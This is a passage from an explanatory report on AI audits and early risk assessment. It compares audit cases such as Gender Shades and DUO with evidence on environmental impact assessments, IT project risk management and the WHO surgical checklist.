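| AstraZeneca | Outside firm hired by the company | No, apart from the researchers' account | No | More discussion and new procedures |
| European trial | The firms themselves | In part | No | Plans to revise assessments |
| Client's model described to Schiff and colleagues | Auditor working for the client | No | Only by the auditor's account | 20 inputs removed, smaller gap between groups |
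| Gender Shades | Independent researchers | Yes, with companies' names | Yes, with the same test | Fewer errors at three companies |
| Twitter | Users, then the company | Yes | No, the company withdrew the feature | Most photographs no longer cropped |
| DUO | Journalists, then outside auditors | Yes | No, the algorithm was out of use | Algorithm stopped, students repaid |

The clearest difference between the cases is whether the audit results were public. The three cases with public results all ended with a change that outsiders could confirm. But most AI audits are internal, and a company that cancels a product after a bad audit has little reason to announce it. Publicity may therefore cause change or only make it easier to see.

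Independence probably helps, because auditors who don't depend on the company for their next contract are freer to publish bad news. But auditors also need to test the models, and to have the access that testing requires. The outsiders AstraZeneca hired did not test any models, so they had no error rates to report. Buolamwini and Gebru could test the face-analysis products as ordinary customers, whereas the auditors of DUO's algorithm needed the agency's cooperation.

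None of these auditors could stop a system themselves, so they depended on a manager, a minister or worried customers to act on their findings. A regulator doesn't have to rely on persuasion. *Can AI be Accountable?* gives the example of Britain's data protection regulator, which fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. Public pressure can partly replace formal authority, but mainly when the organisation cares about its reputation and the flaw is easy to explain. A biased photo crop is easy to show in a single picture, unlike a bad score threshold in a benefits office.

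A follow-up test lets outsiders see whether a fix worked, and a company that expects one has more reason to fix the problem properly. Only the Gender Shades researchers used the same test before and after. Without the second test, the public would have had only the companies' claims that their software had improved.

Six cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since the public cases also tended to involve independent people. They also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because researchers and journalists chose to write about them and nobody knows how many similar audits changed nothing. None of the six covered a project from first plan to release.

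## What do other fields show about assessing early?

Environmental planners, IT companies and surgeons have used structured checks for longer than AI developers have, and researchers have measured some of the results. Discussing risks as a group appears to help projects. But people often record a check as done without doing all of it, and they seldom find out whether their predictions came true. None of these fields is a close match for AI, and the surgical checklist, which is the best tested of these checks, is the least like an assessment at the start of a project.

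### Environmental predictions that someone went back to check

Environmental impact assessment closely resembles what reformers want for AI. A company that wants to open a quarry predicts the effects on neighbours and wildlife before an authority decides whether to allow it, and most of the people at risk are outside the company. These effects are easier to predict than those of AI, because engineers can measure noise and dust at existing quarries, whereas a software update can change how an AI system behaves.

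Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) checked 865 predictions from 28 British projects that had received planning permission. They visited sites, interviewed people and read documents to compare each prediction with what had happened.

| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

The auditors found that 79% of the predictions they could check were accurate or nearly so. The figure for all 865 predictions could be anywhere from 44%, if all the uncheckable ones were wrong, to 88%, if they were all right. The audit also started from the predictions, so a high score would not show that the assessors had thought of all the serious effects.

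Vague wording can make forecasts look better than they are. In an audit of American impact statements, few forecasts were clearly wrong, but only 30% of the effects were close to the forecast without qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. An Australian audit of only numerical, testable predictions about critical effects found an average accuracy of 44%, which fell to 33% where the damage exceeded the forecast. These percentages come from different scoring methods, so they can't be ranked against the British result, but the Australian pattern is worrying because large underestimates do the most damage.

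Such audits are unusual. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) found that checking predictions afterwards was not widespread. *dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, mentions only a handful of studies that have tried it. Once a developer has permission, it has little to gain from learning that its forecast was wrong. Singh and colleagues (2020) want more rigorous methods and regulators with the power to enforce them.

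Assessors can also leave out whole kinds of harm. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) observed that environmental assessments often concentrated on physical and biological effects, partly because the legislation did not fully cover social ones. An AI law that requires assessment of only accuracy and bias could similarly lead assessors to neglect other harms.

It is harder to tell how often an assessment changes a project. Parson judges that environmental assessments have rarely guided decisions as their founders hoped, but this judgement concerns the final decision. A developer who expects an assessment may move a road away from a wetland before writing the first draft, and comparing that draft with the finished road would not reveal the change. Checking whether predictions were accurate doesn't show whether the assessment changed the project either, because a company can correctly predict damage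 and still go ahead with the plan that causes it.

Environmental assessment can be slow. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality calculated that full US environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, with a median of 3.5 years. This time runs from the official notice to the decision and includes waiting for money, engineering work and other permits, so it doesn't show how much sooner the same projects would have started without an assessment. Fewer than 1% of federal environmental reviews involve a full statement, and these tend to concern the largest and most disputed projects. Stanford's review of AI research takes one to two weeks, so an early review need not take years, although Stanford's panel reads a short statement and does no fieldwork.

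### A data protection assessment that changed Microsoft Office

Data protection assessments are much closer to AI in subject matter, and for a tool like the city's they may be part of the same exercise as the AI risk assessment. Organisations rarely publish them, so outsiders usually can't compare them with the finished system.

In 2018 the Dutch government commissioned an assessment, which it later published, of Microsoft Office, which ran on about 300,000 government computers. The assessors found eight high risks, mostly because Office sent Microsoft data about how people used it without telling them enough or letting them stop the collection. The government then negotiated with Microsoft, which changed its contract and added privacy controls. In 2019 a second assessment concluded that the changes had dealt with the eight risks in the main desktop version, though problems remained in the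 online and mobile versions.

This assessment found risks and led Microsoft to change its software, and a second round checked the changes. However, it came long after Microsoft had designed the software, and one prominent success can't show what a typical assessment achieves. The Dutch state was also a very large customer. A single city that raised the same objections with its supplier might not get any changes.

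### Risk management in IT projects

IT projects are the closest to AI projects in how they are run, with similar suppliers, contracts and deadlines. But researchers who study IT projects usually measure whether the project succeeded for the organisation. By that measure, a benefits tool that harms claimants could still count as a success if it arrived on time, stayed within budget and pleased its managers.

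De Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann (2010), in *Does risk management contribute to IT project success?*, reviewed about ten years of evidence. Researchers had learned a lot about why IT projects fail, but there was very little evidence that project teams used this knowledge to manage their risks.

*Risk management does (not) contribute to project success* (De Bakker, 2009) explains why risk management doesn't always produce the better information, and so the better plans, that it is meant to. Teams often skip some of the usual steps, which run from identifying risks to monitoring them, or do them in a different order. Some managers deny or ignore risks, or put off responding to them, and people who want a project approved may deliberately understate its dangers. Some risks also have no known probability, so the standard calculations don't work for them.

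De Bakker then interviewed the project manager, two consultants and a senior user from a project to install business software at a large food company. The manager had held sessions to identify risks, without ordinary users, and had given each risk to a named person. Everyone except the senior user thought that risk management had influenced the result, and they rated naming a responsible person as the strongest influence. All four called the project a success, yet users complained, "We have regressed 10 years," and staff in one part of the business had to go back to sending faxes.

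A later experiment provides stronger evidence than the four interviews, which can suggest how risk management helps but can't prove that it does. *The communicative effect of risk identification on project success* (de Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann, 2014) studied 53 project groups and tested a single activity, identifying risks. This improved both the measured result and the groups' own opinion of it, and communication between members played a crucial part. According to the summary of de Bakker's thesis, *Dialogue on risk effects of project risk management on project success*, the benefit came when the group discussed the risks together, which gave people a shared view of the situation and prompted them to act.

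If this holds for larger projects, who attends the meeting may matter as much as what goes on the form, and an official who fills in a risk template alone would get little of the benefit. The experiment did not test whether the groups protected people outside the project, and a friendly team can still agree on a plan that is bad for them.

A much larger body of research fits this explanation. Dongus (2015), in *Risk, Governance, and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, combined 157 studies covering 22,150 projects. He calculated how strongly various features of a project went together with its performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

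| Feature of the project | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Trust | 0.52 |
| Coordination of people's work | 0.50 |
| Communication | 0.45 |
| User participation | 0.39 |
| Standard performance criteria | 0.37 |
| Standard development procedures | 0.30 |
| Project size | −0.08 |

Formal procedures and relationships between people were both linked to success, but the link was generally stronger for relationships. The direction of cause is uncertain, because trust may help a project succeed, but people also trust one another more when a project is going well. Formal risk management was not among the 22 features, so the figures support de Bakker's explanation only indirectly.

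Dongus also studied a rare case in which researchers could see both the risk ratings made before the contract and how the projects turned out. At a large software supplier, staff from finance, law and project management met before each contract was signed and rated the project as low, medium or high risk. Dongus compared the ratings with the profits on 81 completed projects, which averaged 29% of revenue. Profit was about 12 percentage points lower for each step up the risk scale, or about 5 points lower after he removed three unusual projects.

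So a group of experienced people could say something useful about a project before it began. They had an easier job than someone assessing a new AI system, because the supplier they worked for had done many similar projects and cared about one measurable result. They also rated the risk to the supplier's profit, not the risk to the customer.

The ratings did not necessarily improve the projects. The high-risk projects did worse than the others, which suggests that the supplier did not remove every danger it identified. They might have done even worse without the meetings, but to test this the supplier would have had to hold meetings for some projects and not for others.

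Later surveys have not settled the question. *Does risk management components influence on project success?* (2024) surveyed 261 IT professionals and found that success was linked to carrying out the responses to risks, but that risk management as a whole had no influence on it. The results of such a questionnaire depend heavily on what people understand by "risk management".

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

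The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team stops three times to confirm them aloud, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They check, for example, that they have the right patient, that any antibiotics needed have been given, and that no sponge is missing.

Using a surgical checklist is very different from assessing an AI project at the outset. Surgeons repeat the same operations, know most of the dangers and usually see the result within weeks. The checklist reminds them of steps they already know, whereas an early AI assessor has to think of harms that may be new. Surgical teams also go through it minutes before the operation, so it is more like a final check before launching a system. The checklist is still useful here because researchers have counted deaths and complications, and studies of AI assessment almost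 never measure outcomes of this kind.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district in Tanzania. They recorded results for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

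Some of the measured changes make this plausible. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which should prevent infections. But at one hospital in a rich country, the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients for whom staff completed all six measured safety steps stayed at 94%. Staff there may have communicated better, which nobody measured, or something other than the checklist may have been responsible.

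The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept it under a year to limit the influence of other changes, and found that having an observer in the room did not explain the result. Staff still knew their hospital was part of a trial. The evidence on deaths was also weaker in rich countries, where the rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from roughly 18 deaths to 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

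### Ontario's hospitals adopt it together

Surgical checklists spread to thousands of hospitals after 2009. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used one, and published the figures. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

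| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Patients who went home the same day | About 10% | About 61% |
| How the checklist arrived | Local leaders, training and visits from the researchers | Public reporting, with no compulsory team training |
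| Who recorded complications | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | Hospitals, in routine administrative records |
| Comparison group | None | None |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the small fall was real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

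In a reply published by Longwoods, some doctors who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and worried that patients would suffer if hospitals lost faith in the checklist. These doctors knew the programme well but also had a reason to defend it.

### How both results could be right

One possible explanation is that some hospitals adopted the checklist only on paper. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, though an article in The Hospitalist was headlined *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Nearly all the hospitals had run training or another special programme for the checklist, so they did more than hand out a form. But as Urbach and colleagues point out, the hospitals introduced it in different ways, and nobody independently checked how well teams used it.

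Surgical teams can record many more checks than they complete. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) reports on videos of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room. Teams completed 47% of the checklist items, but the medical records showed 89% as completed. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a similar gap in a Belgian surgical team. Both cases are small and neither comes from Ontario, but they show why a completed checklist is poor evidence that a team did the checks.

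A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that the checklist helps only when a team uses it fully, that no team did so before, and that all operations are equally risky. Then:

death rate afterwards = 0.71% × (1 − share of operations with full use × fall in deaths from full use)

Very different combinations produce Ontario's 0.65%:

| Share of operations with full use | Fall in deaths from full use | Death rate afterwards |
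|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5% | 0.65% |
| 39% | 22% | 0.65% |
| 18% | 47% | 0.65% |

The first row assumes that the checklist is weak but every team uses it, while the last assumes that it works as well as it did in the eight-hospital study but most teams only pretend to use it. The 39% in the middle comes from a Dutch hospital that measured how often the checklist was fully completed after it became compulsory. Ontario's death rates alone can't show which row is closest to the truth.

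Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist doesn't solve the problem. At the Dutch hospital, compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for patients whose teams didn't use it at all. Skipping a checklist is unlikely to raise the odds of death that much. Staff probably skip it most often in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. Comparing AI teams that chose to assess their risks with teams that didn't could mislead in the same way, because careful teams are more likely to do an assessment.

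The other explanation is that the eight-hospital study exaggerated the benefit. When researchers compare results before and after a change, they can credit the change with improvements that would have happened anyway. Surgical results tend to improve over time, and volunteers who know they are in a trial may take more care. The Ontario study also used a before-and-after comparison, but it covered almost every hospital in the province and used existing records. Improvement over time would have made Ontario's checklists look better, so it can't easily explain why they had so little effect.

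Selective publication can further exaggerate a method's benefits. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, a few such changes would occur by chance. A researcher at one of the six could have reported a success in good faith, while the other hospitals' results went unpublished. Published accounts of AI assessments may be selected in the same way.

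The patients differed as well. Most people in Ontario had minor surgery and went home the same day, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The hospitals in poorer countries had more room to improve, and their death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

### What better-designed studies added

In 2014, Urbach and colleagues wrote that no randomised trial had shown the surgical checklist to be effective. Two trials appeared the following year, and *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies, covers both. In a randomised trial of 700 patients at a hospital in India, 5.7% of the checklist group died, compared with 10.0% of the others. In Norway, researchers randomised the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals began using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could be due to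 chance.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) summarises a study of all admissions to Scotland's acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6% in relative terms after hospitals introduced the WHO surgical checklist, and the decline was much faster during its introduction than before. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the fall. However, the checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, and it is not known how much of the fall the checklist caused by itself.

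Reviews that combine many studies agree that complications and deaths are lower with the checklist. But *Safety of surgery* (2024), which assessed the quality of those reviews, rated confidence in their results as "critically low". Most of the underlying studies were also observational rather than randomised. The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, though less than the first study suggested. Researchers needed several large studies to learn even this much about a 19-item list whose results appear within a month. The effects of an early AI assessment may take years to appear and may fall on people the project team never meets.
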